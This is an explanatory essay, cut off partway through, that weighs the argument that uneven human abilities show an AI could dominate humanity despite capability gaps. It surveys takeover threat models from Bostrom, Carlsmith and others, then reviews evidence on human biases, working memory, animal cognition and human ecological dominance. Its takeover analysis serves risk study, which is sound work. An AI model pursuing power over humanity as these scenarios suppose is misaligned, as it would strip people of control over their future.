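# Uneven human cognitive abilities as evidence that dominance does not require uniform competence

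## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

The argument from uneven human abilities holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could gain power over humanity while it was still bad at many things. Some writers on AI risk infer this from the human case, since people came to control much of what happens on Earth despite being bad at many mental tasks. On this view, an AI system's mistakes should not reassure people much.

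Psychologists have documented at length human weaknesses such as cognitive biases, which are systematic, predictable departures from a stated norm of logic, probability or consistent choice. People can also hold and manipulate only a handful of items at once in working memory. Yet humans also produced calculus and container shipping. A capability profile like this is uneven, or "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that an observer would expect to be about as hard. Ethan Mollick recalls in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, because AI did some work superbly and other work terribly in ways that did not fit human intuitions about difficulty. A capability gap is an ability in which an AI system is clearly weaker than competent humans.

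Dominance means one group's lasting power to decide what happens to another, whether or not it uses that power. Humans dominate chimpanzees in this sense even when they leave them alone. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes, with no clear way for people to regain control.

With those terms in place, the argument has four steps:

1. Human abilities are uneven.
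2. Humans became dominant over other species all the same.
3. So dominance does not require uniform competence.
4. So the capability gaps of AI systems offer little protection against takeover.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, because a single species that became dominant without all-round competence shows that dominance does not always require it. Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Many good drivers have no sense of smell, so driving does not require every sense, but that does not mean a blind person can drive safely.

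It helps to pull apart three conclusions that are easy to run together, in rising order of strength:

- Unevenness is compatible with dominance.
- Unevenness in general is no safeguard: the bare fact that a system is uneven gives people no reason to feel safe from it.
- The particular gaps of AI systems are no safeguard.

The argument's three possible claims need progressively more support. If steps 1 and 2 are true, the human record is enough to establish that uneven abilities are compatible with dominance. Showing that unevenness in general is no safeguard requires knowing how uneven minds usually fare, and humans are a single case, chosen because they became dominant. Deciding whether the actual gaps in AI systems would prevent a takeover requires a list of what the systems cannot do, an account of what a takeover would demand, and a judgement on each missing ability.

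That judgement depends on whether the weak ability is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole undertaking because nothing else can substitute for it. It is not a bottleneck if there is a workaround, such as a tool, helper, procedure or different plan that achieves the goal without it. Sight is a bottleneck for a human driver, while working memory is much less of one for anyone who can write things down. So a person could agree that unevenness in general is no safeguard and still think that one specific gap, such as an inability to keep a months-long plan on track, protects people rather well.

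### Uneven compared with what?

To call a mind uneven is to measure it against something, and writers on the subject do not always say what.

Psychologists who study bias compare people's answers with the ones that logic or probability theory gives. People fall short of this ideal, but so would a mind that was mediocre at everything, so falling short does not by itself show unevenness. Humans can also be compared with other species. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, writes that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains and not to any special strength of muscle or sharpness of teeth. By that comparison, humans are physically weak but unmatched in ingenuity. A third approach is to compare a mind's abilities with each other, as the definition of a jagged profile does.

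That definition depends on an observer who expects two tasks to be about equally hard, and the observer is nearly always human. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, defines jaggedness as AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses relative to humans. Taken literally, this makes the human profile perfectly flat, because humans have no strengths or weaknesses relative to humans. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes a popular sketch of AI progress that shows human ability as a clean blue circle. A personal blog post, Overconfidence Effect's *Jagged intelligence*, counters that people think their own abilities are balanced because they measure ability against themselves.

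Measuring AI against ourselves does not fully explain why its abilities look uneven, though. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that in people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, while AI tools do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on others much like them. This difference in how abilities correlate remains even when observers account for their human point of view. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats uneven AI performance as a reason to distrust very general comparisons between people and machines.

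The argument can look stronger than it is because it measures humans and AI systems against different standards. Step 1 usually compares people with an ideal norm, such as probability theory for their judgments of probability. Step 4 compares AI systems with competent humans, whom an AI system would have to overpower. For the human case to match the AI case closely, people must have been worse than their rivals at something that mattered in the contest, and won anyway. Human muscles and teeth meet that condition. Errors about probability would meet it only if some rival species had made fewer of them and benefited, and chimpanzees, for example, never did.

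### Where the pieces come from

Nobody seems to have published a paper defending the whole argument, from human weaknesses to AI takeover. The four steps are reconstructed from remarks that several people made for their own purposes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* credits the sentence to his book *Superintelligence*, while Stafforini's online collection of quotations credits it to a question session Bostrom held on Reddit in September 2014. In Bostrom's account, humans filled the niche because they got there first, not because they were the best fit for it.

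This remark is about how little ability the job required. It is not evidence about unevenness, since the stupidest species able to do the job might have been equally stupid in every respect. It is also consistent with every relevant ability having a hard minimum that humans barely meet. In that case, an AI system that fell below the minimum in even one ability would fail.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds versions of the comparison between humans and chimpanzees in Bostrom, in Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", in Toby Ord and in Richard Ngo's "second species argument". The reasoning is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent. If chimpanzees had had a say, they should therefore have been careful about building humans, and humans should be careful about building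 agents more intelligent than themselves.

Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species has limits, and one can dispute whether intelligence best explains it. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

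The chimpanzee comparison concerns an overall advantage in intelligence and does not involve human weaknesses. Someone could accept it and still believe that only a system without serious gaps would have such an advantage over people.

Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system allows for uneven abilities. The system must outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that confer power when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, political and military strategy, engineering and persuasion, but it can be weak at other tasks. Skill at these tasks is not enough, however. The system must also make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models must represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power over humans would lead to.

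Carlsmith also allows, in a footnote, that his general picture may require a fuller automation of human abilities than "some set of tasks" implies. In a 2022 talk on the report, he listed keeping a system specialised, and so unable to do much across many domains, among the ways to prevent dangerous behaviour, though he thought all such measures risky to rely on as capabilities grow. He therefore thinks some gaps in a system's abilities might offer protection for a while, which differs from the view that gaps offer none.

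Carlsmith also qualifies the human side of the comparison in his footnotes. He writes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of what people can do depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that generations pass on and improve until no individual could have invented them alone. The powerful human actors have always been groups with technology. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could form groups too. How far numbers would make up for individual weaknesses depends partly on correlated errors, which many members of a group make together, so adding members does not cancel them. Copies of one model would probably share many such errors.

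Forum writers have pushed the chimpanzee comparison further than Carlsmith does. One commenter held that people are only slightly better than apes at language and abstract reasoning, and that this was basically enough to dominate them completely. If that is right, a small lead in the right abilities can be enough for dominance. Another participant objected that chimpanzees do not have language at all, so the human lead is a difference in kind, and that a still cleverer mind could not repeat it because there is no higher level to reach. The reply was that differences in kind are easy to spot afterwards, but that nobody could have predicted which feature would matter before humans took over. Both sides argued from intuition, and the answer depends on evidence about how humans came to dominate.

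The most recent of the well-known remarks, and the least developed, is a picture caption in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, describes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as at once a genius polymath and a confused grade schooler. He notes in the caption to a drawing that shows human intelligence in blue and AI in red that "human intelligence is also jagged in its own different way". He draws no conclusion from this about power or takeover.

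Karpathy qualifies the argument in *The space of minds*, where he calls LLMs "a lot more spiky/jagged". His reason is that animals evolved in varied and hostile surroundings where failure at any task could mean death, which pushed them towards general ability. A language model faces no such threat when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". If he is right, LLMs are much more uneven than people, so human dominance is weak evidence about whether a machine that uneven could dominate.

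Two other works reach something like step 4 without arguing from human history. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), on AI and national security, recommends watching a few high-stakes abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. On this view, an AI system may be a security concern even while it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. That seems right, but a system can be a security concern without being close to taking over anything.

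Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to the full conclusion. They hold that control over AI can become inadequate even if AI does not surpass humans in every cognitive domain, because more limited systems can create difficult control problems when organisations deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions. But they also write that each stage on the way to catastrophe needs its own argument, and that exceptional performance on a cognitive task is no evidence of a complete pathway to extinction.

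### The intuition on the other side

Many people who see an AI system fail at something easy draw the opposite lesson. In the summer of 2025, AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

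Gaining power over billions of people who would resist is much harder than getting a car to a garage, and it seems to require the same grasp of what one is trying to do. Among people, failing at the easier task is good evidence that someone would fail at the harder one. An employer who saw a job applicant arrive at the garage without the car would not put that applicant in charge of a shipping fleet. Odd failures also have many chances to occur during a long plan, and a planner cannot easily avoid failures that are hard to predict.

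The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fully accepts step 1. He wrote a book about the flaws of the human mind, including shaky memory, weak self-control and confirmation bias. He declines to rank people above machines or machines above people, since each is better at some things and worse at others. But he emphasizes one weakness of AI, arguing that no system can reason reliably unless it can maintain models of the world, however much memory or computing power it has. If he is right, lacking such models would limit a system at anything that depends on reliable reasoning, as a long and difficult plan presumably does. Determining whether current systems lack them requires up-to-date evidence.

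A computational physicist's essay, *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom*, reaches a similar conclusion from how developers build software. Development removes the flaws that hurt a system in its own field and leaves the others. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, had no effect on his chess. The essay argues that a very capable AI system should therefore be flawed too, especially at things nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. Its author also draws the opposite lesson from the human comparison, remarking that eight billion human beings are general intelligences incapable of world domination.

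Fischer was badly wrong about the world and still beat nearly everyone at chess, so his example can support either side, depending on whether taking over would draw on an AI's strengths or expose its weaknesses. One commenter on the essay argued that it would draw on strengths, because companies will want AI that can plan strategically, get people to do things, break and defend computer systems and run large organisations, and seizing control of humanity has a lot in common with running a multinational corporation. If so, developers have a commercial reason to close the gaps in ability that might have protected people. Another commenter agreed that those were the relevant abilities but thought a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best at all of them, which he considered very unlikely because specialists would always do better. His view directly contradicts step 4, since it implies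 that one mediocre ability is enough to make the attempt fail.

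## How uneven are human cognitive abilities?

The argument assumes that human abilities are uneven, and many psychology experiments can be used to check this. Psychologists have compared people's judgments with the rules of probability, people's performance with that of other animals and, less often, the same people's performance on similar tasks. Some of the famous results are weaker than their reputation suggests, and one or two are stranger than it suggests.

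### How much people can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one because the group already means something to them. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2 as an example of seven separate items, and 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits, as an example of four chunks.

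Much of the difference between a limit of seven items and a limit of four comes from how much people can use what they already know. When experimenters keep them from grouping items or drawing on long-term memory, the limit drops to about four, give or take one, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. The limit also depends on the material. People can repeat back around eight digits but only about six concrete words, and they can hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes.

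Researchers still disagree about how many units working memory can hold. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing Cowan's four-unit model with a rival seven-unit model. In the first three, capacity was the same for long and short viewing once the researchers allowed for people directing their attention more times during the long one. This counts against the suspicion that the higher estimates came from experiments that show their material for longer.

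*Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* describes an experiment in which people rebuilt six-block towers from memory and made them more stable than the originals. Six blocks is more than most current estimates of how many items people can hold in memory at once, so the experimenters worried that people were guessing. They repeated the study with four blocks, a more cautious choice given those estimates.

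Which estimate is correct matters little to the argument about dominance. All of them are far below the number of things an engineer must keep track of when designing a bridge, and engineers manage with the help of paper and colleagues. A low limit also does not by itself make a mind uneven.

### Linda and the Harvard question

The best-known demonstration that people misjudge probability is about a woman named Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared about discrimination and demonstrated against nuclear power. They then asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement.

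Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" cannot be the more probable description, but 85% of 142 students picked it. Doctoral students in decision science at Stanford did about as badly on a version with a longer list of statements. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

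The students may have been reading the question the way people normally read questions, rather than reasoning badly. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may reasonably take the plain option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the plain option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. The error became less common, but 57% of people still made it, so the wording explains only part of the effect.

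Unlike the Linda problem, reading a medical test has practical consequences. NEJM's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice* (2011) describes a question that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 medical students, residents and attending physicians at Harvard in 1978. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive, and you know nothing else about them, how likely are they to have the disease?

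Imagine that 100,000 people take the test, and assume that it has perfect sensitivity, meaning that it catches every real case.

- 100 people have the disease, and all 100 test positive.
- 99,900 people do not have it, and 5% of them, or 4,995, test positive anyway.
- That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 are real.

The answer is 100 / 5,095, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

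P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

Only 11 of the 60 people at Harvard answered this question correctly, and the most common answer was 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked the question again and reported the results in 2014 in *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Of the 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students asked, 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was still 95%, given by 27 people, according to Greenspun (2015) in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*. Both samples are small, but the results were similar 36 years apart.

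The question is flawed because it omits the test's sensitivity, so a careful reader has to assume one. This doesn't make the wrong answers right, because a less sensitive test would lower the correct figure further, to about 1.6% at a sensitivity of 80%. The phrase "false-positive rate" is a bigger problem. Someone who takes it to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong will answer 95%, which would be correct under that reading. Doctors should know what the term means, but misreading it is a different failure from being unable to reason about rare diseases.

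### The same sum in a different format

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that the difficulty comes largely from how researchers present the numbers. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), they gave 60 students in Salzburg problems like the Harvard one, sometimes with percentages and sometimes with natural frequencies, the counts a person would get by going through cases one by one. With natural frequencies, the Harvard question becomes: out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the rest also test positive. How many of those who test positive have the disease?

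Now the answer, 1 in 51, is easier to see. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, with just one sick person to compare with 50 healthy ones, whereas someone given percentages has to remember the rarity and multiply by it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students reasoned correctly on 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with natural frequencies.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1996) found a larger improvement on the Harvard question itself. About 12% of their participants solved the original wording, and 76% solved a version written in frequencies. Frequency wording also reduces errors on the Linda problem. When Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked how many out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from 91% to 22%.

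These are among the largest effects, however. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of studies and found that about 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people got the wrong answer.

Gigerenzer takes these results as a defence of human reasoning. People met counts of events long before anybody invented percentages, so it would be odd if they were best at percentages. This seems a fair reply to anyone who says that humans cannot reason about probability, but a poor one to the claim that human abilities are uneven. If far more people can answer one version of the question than the other, their abilities are uneven, because the two versions have the same structure and the same answer, and a mathematician would expect them to be about equally hard.

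### When an error is worth making

Another defence is that the errors are real but are not flaws. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) reports that psychologists have described more than 200 biases. It also points out that biased reasoning often works well enough in everyday life, especially given the time that better reasoning would take.

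Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this thought into a method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They do not ask what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would conclude. They ask which way of thinking gives the best result after paying for the thinking:

best strategy = the one that maximises (expected value of the outcome − expected cost of the computation)

Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Suppose that someone starts from a number that is 32 units too low, and that each round of thought halves the remaining error. Each unit of error costs them a penny, and each round of thought takes effort they value at three pence. The first three rounds remove 16, 8 and 4 units, so they are worth doing. A fourth would remove only 2, so the person should stop after the third, still 4 units too low. For the same reason, someone who started too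 high should stop too high. The result is a systematic error, or cognitive bias, in someone who has managed their effort perfectly. Lieder, Griffiths and others have proposed a more elaborate model of anchoring along these lines.

Researchers can make almost any mistake look efficient if they are free to choose how much effort thinking takes in their model. Lieder and Griffiths treat their assumption as a starting point to test and revise. One test is to increase the penalty for mistakes. If people are saving effort, they should think harder and do better when more depends on the answer.

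In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) tested whether large rewards reduce bias. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that bring out four well-known biases, including anchoring and the neglect of how rare a disease is. Some students stood to win very large sums for correct answers. These students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better or no better at all, so most of the errors did not come from lack of effort. Perhaps the students could not have found the right method during the experiment, however hard they tried. A resource-rational account can accommodate this by treating a method that someone has not learned as unavailable, but then it explains less about why particular people go wrong.

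Whether a bias counts as a flaw also matters less to the argument about dominance than it does in psychology, because a rival with the right answer would still have had some advantage over humans who reached a wrong one efficiently.

### Which biases hold up

Many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate over the past decade or so. A list of human weaknesses written in 2010 would include several that nobody should now rely on. The classic biases have replicated better than most findings.

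In the first Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 experiments with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people. Anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost effect, in which people are keener to use a ticket they have paid for than an identical free one, all replicated strongly. The framing effect replicated at roughly half its original size. In this effect, people prefer a safe option when they read about lives saved, but prefer a gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The two clear failures tested whether subtle cues, a glimpse of the American flag or of money, shift people's political and social attitudes.

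The second Many Labs project (2018) tried to replicate 28 findings with over 15,000 people, and about half replicated. It again found that people are more willing to travel across town to save a few dollars on a cheap item than on an expensive one. It did not replicate a well-known result about inconsistent choice. Eldar Shafir had reported in 1993 that people asked to choose an option tend to choose the one with more extreme good and bad points, while people asked to reject an option tend to reject that same one.

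The idea that self-control runs down with use has also held up poorly. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Marcus may well be right that human self-control is weak, but the earlier experiment no longer supports that claim.

The two Many Labs projects included neither the Linda problem nor the Harvard question. However, many researchers have reproduced the Linda effect in single laboratories, and the 2014 repeat of the Harvard question produced almost the same result as the original. The errors are therefore real, but researchers still dispute how far they reflect human reasoning in general rather than the way people handle a few peculiar sentences.

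### Where animals do as well or better

None of these errors shows that people were ever worse than a rival species, but in a small number of studies, animals appear to outperform people.

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, describes a memory test in which the best performer was Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Inoue and Matsuzawa began teaching him and other young chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 when they were four years old. In the test, five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen and then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in numerical order, and random guessing would succeed only once in 120 attempts. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the shortest time is too short for the eye to move around the screen.

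At 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of nine students both scored about 80%, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. At 210 milliseconds, the students' score fell to about 40%, as Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports, while Ayumu's hardly declined.

Ayumu outscored the students, but they had only one session of 50 trials, while he had ten such sessions and had worked with numerals on screens for years. His mother Ai, who took the same test, did worse than the average student. After practice, two people in Silberberg and Kearns (2009), *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, matched Ayumu's score of about 79%. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on 15,000 trials over about 15 weeks. By the end, both students got nearly everything right and substantially outperformed Ayumu. Cook and Wilson also complained, in a letter to *Science* quoted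 in Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, that people had kept repeating the original claim uncritically.

Matsuzawa maintains, in a passage that *Primate Memory* reproduces, that people improve with practice but that none has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy. The two sides seem partly to be discussing different tests. In a harder one, nine numerals stay visible until the player touches the first, and then the other eight vanish. Ayumu could do this with over 80% accuracy after looking for about two-thirds of a second. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, accept that trained humans can equal him on the five-numeral test but say that nobody has shown the same on the nine-numeral one. Matsuzawa co-wrote that paper, so its assessment is not independent, but it does describe where things stood at the time.

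Even if Ayumu is better at this, he might be an unusual chimpanzee. Chimpanzees' working memory generally seems similar to ours. In a different test, they had to search a set of boxes without returning to ones they had already tried. The best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. Cowan and Miller gave the same numbers for humans, but the tasks differ too much for the match to mean much.

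Martin and colleagues' own experiment tested competition, which is closer to the subject of dominance. Two chimpanzees sat at touch screens and each pressed left or right. One, the Matcher, won food if both pressed the same side, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they pressed different sides. Game theory predicts that the players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

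If the Matcher's reward for matching on the left goes up, the equilibrium prediction is that the Mismatcher changes behavior, although one might expect the Matcher to press left more often. Suppose the Matcher's reward is three times as large for a match on the left as for a match on the right. The Mismatcher then has to press right often enough that the Matcher has no reason to prefer either side. If p is the fraction of the time the Mismatcher presses right, then 3 × (1 − p) = 1 × p, so p = 0.75.

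In theory, Mismatchers in the three games should press right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The chimpanzees did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. In the one game that humans also played, the chimpanzees were off the predicted frequencies by 0.02 on average, and two groups of humans, from Japan and from Bossou in Guinea, were off by about 0.135. The chimpanzees had played more rounds, but they were still closer to the predictions when the researchers counted only their first 400, the same number that the humans played.

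Martin and colleagues acknowledge the weak points. The chimpanzees were mothers playing their own offspring, while the humans were strangers, and the rewards differed. When comparing how fast the two species learned, the researchers left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions because the animals kept pressing the same side. The humans also could not talk, although talking is one of the main things people do when they compete or cooperate. Finally, the chimpanzees played only other chimpanzees. Being nearer to equilibrium makes a player harder to exploit, but nobody tested whether a chimpanzee would beat a person.

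### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, which is based on an American game show, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door, which is empty, and offers the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three and the host has removed the other wrong door. Most people think the odds are now even and keep their first choice. They did so about 85% of the time across 13 studies cited in *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018).

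Herbranson and Schroeder, in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, had six pigeons play a version of the Monty Hall game, with three lit keys for doors and grain for a prize. The birds switched on 36% of trials on the first day and on 96% by the thirtieth. When the researchers changed the game so that staying won twice as often as switching, six other pigeons learned to stay. Six students who played the original version on a touch screen switched on 57% of trials at first and on only 66% by the end of 200 trials. People often settle near that level, switching about as often as switching wins. This is a mistake, though it feels reasonable, because switching two-thirds of the time wins about 56% of trials and always switching wins 67%.

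The pigeons had 30 days of practice at up to 100 trials a day, though, more than ten times what the students had. They were also hungry, while the students were playing for points. People did better in other experiments. In *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children* (Mazur and Kahlbaugh, 2012), students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. When switching won 90% of the time, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly every time. Watzek and colleagues tested students, capuchin monkeys and rhesus macaques on a computer game with almost no instructions. All three species learned to switch, but the students switched slightly more often and learned slightly sooner.

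So the pigeons' victory is doubtful, and so is Ayumu's on the five-numeral test. The chimpanzees' record in competitive games is better supported, but it comes from one laboratory's animals. Even if humans never lose to other species, their abilities are still uneven by comparison, because the size of their lead varies greatly from task to task. Humans are far ahead at algebra, but they need weeks of practice to clearly outperform one young chimpanzee at recalling five briefly shown numerals. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that pigeons can even learn to sort images of tissue into benign and malignant as well as experienced pathologists.

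Still, these cases support the argument only weakly, because remembering numerals for a fifth of a second never mattered in any contest between humans and chimpanzees. Predicting an opponent's next move might have mattered, so the competitive games are the animal result most worth repeating with more chimpanzees.

### One person, one problem, two results

After the computer game, Watzek and colleagues gave the students the Monty Hall problem as a written puzzle. Of the 162 who did not already know it, only 32 chose to switch. Students who had just spent up to 500 rounds learning to switch on the screen did no better overall than students who had spent the time on something unrelated.

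The switchers do not seem to have understood the problem either. About 28% of them wrote that the two doors were equally likely, the same share as among those who stayed. They were just less attached to their first pick. Watzek and colleagues suggest that people learn from repeated wins and losses differently from how they reason from a description, and that words may even interfere with the learning. That would help explain why their students, who had almost no instructions, did so well.

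Korteling and colleagues attribute this sort of pattern to evolution. The brain's abilities to see, move and recognise things evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning, by their estimate, is probably less than 100,000 years old. Tying a shoelace involves millions of signals from muscles, tendons, eyes and ears, yet people do it while thinking about something else. Long division takes far less computation but needs a person's full attention. The dates are rough and the evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the contrast between the two tasks is not in doubt.

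Comparing human abilities with each other best supports the first step of the argument, and it doesn't require a comparison with another species. People are also uneven when measured against probability theory, since they can handle counts but stumble over percentages, and when measured against other animals, since their lead ranges from enormous to nonexistent. The doctors who said 95% and the students who could win a game they could not think through on paper are stronger evidence for the claim than the Linda effect or Ayumu's lead on the five-numeral test, because most of the Linda effect can disappear with a change of wording and Ayumu's lead disappears when people practice.

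## Why did humans come to dominate other species?

Humans decide where most large animals live and how many of them there are, even though human doctors can misread a medical test. What human weaknesses imply about AI depends on which abilities gave humans that power. If humans became powerful mainly by copying one another, for example, their trouble with percentages may hardly have mattered.

### How far human dominance reaches

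One crude way to measure dominance is to weigh the animals. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected population counts for several hundred species and used them to estimate the rest. Their totals, in live weight, are:

| Group | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 (range 20 to 80) |
| Wild land mammals | 20 (range 13 to 38) |

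People and their livestock outweigh wild mammals by about 17 to 1. Wild land mammals weigh about 3 kg in total for each living person. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) had earlier counted only the carbon in each group, and its figures give a ratio of about 23 to 1.

Most of this gap is recent. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Since then, the total weight of humans and domesticated mammals has grown more than fivefold, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

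Weight is an imperfect measure of power, since livestock outweigh people but do not dominate other species. Their weight is evidence of human dominance only because people decide how many cattle are born and when they die. Movement also points to human dominance, without relying on livestock. Milo (2025) and his co-authors estimate that human travel moves about 40 times as much biomass as all wild birds, land mammals, insects and other land arthropods combined.

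Humans probably began influencing other animals long before they began farming. Most of the largest land animals died out over roughly the last 50,000 years. Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more survived, according to Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. They blame humans, mainly because large animals died out while small animals and plants mostly survived, and because the extinctions came at different times in different places, often after people arrived. A changing climate should have harmed small species too, whereas hunting harms large animals most because they breed slowly.

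Two global studies link the loss of large animals to humans. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared extinctions country by country and found that the severity of the extinctions was closely tied to where humans and their extinct relatives had lived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the DNA of 139 large species that survived. The populations of 91% of these species shrank, and the declines became widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than the climate.

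The dissent comes mostly from studies of North America. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate how human and animal numbers changed, and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, applied a different statistical method and found no link with human numbers. Critics replied that nobody has an accurate measure of population for the period. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, also warns that archaeological sites with the remains of these animals are rare. The worldwide pattern is hard to explain without people, but the cause of many North American extinctions remains uncertain.

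Human dominance also has clear limits. Malaria caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). Of the 53 countries that reported on mosquito resistance to the main insecticide used on bed nets, 48 have confirmed it. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* reports that land arthropods weigh about as much as humans and livestock together, and that nearly all of them are wild. Richardson, McCoy and colleagues (2025) find in *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* that rats are becoming more common in cities, where humans have more control than anywhere else.

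People have sometimes defeated small organisms, as when they eradicated smallpox. But species that breed fast and hide well can survive a far more intelligent opponent. People are large, breed slowly and are easy to find, so this limit on human power is not much comfort to anyone worried about AI.

### Reasoning, copying and cooperating

John Tooby and Irven DeVore (1987) suggested that humans live in a "cognitive niche", and Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Plants and animals protect themselves with shells, poisons and speed, which take many generations to evolve. A person who can reason about cause and effect can invent a snare, or a way to wash out a poison, within one lifetime, which is too fast for the animal or plant to evolve a new defense. Pinker adds that language and cooperation evolved together with this reasoning, because know-how is worth more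 to someone who can trade it and people lose little by sharing it.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that people are clever, but nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. People manage because they copy those around them, often without knowing why a method works. Occasionally someone improves a method, by insight or luck, and others copy the improvement. *The Cultural Niche* credits this cumulative culture with kayaks and snow houses.

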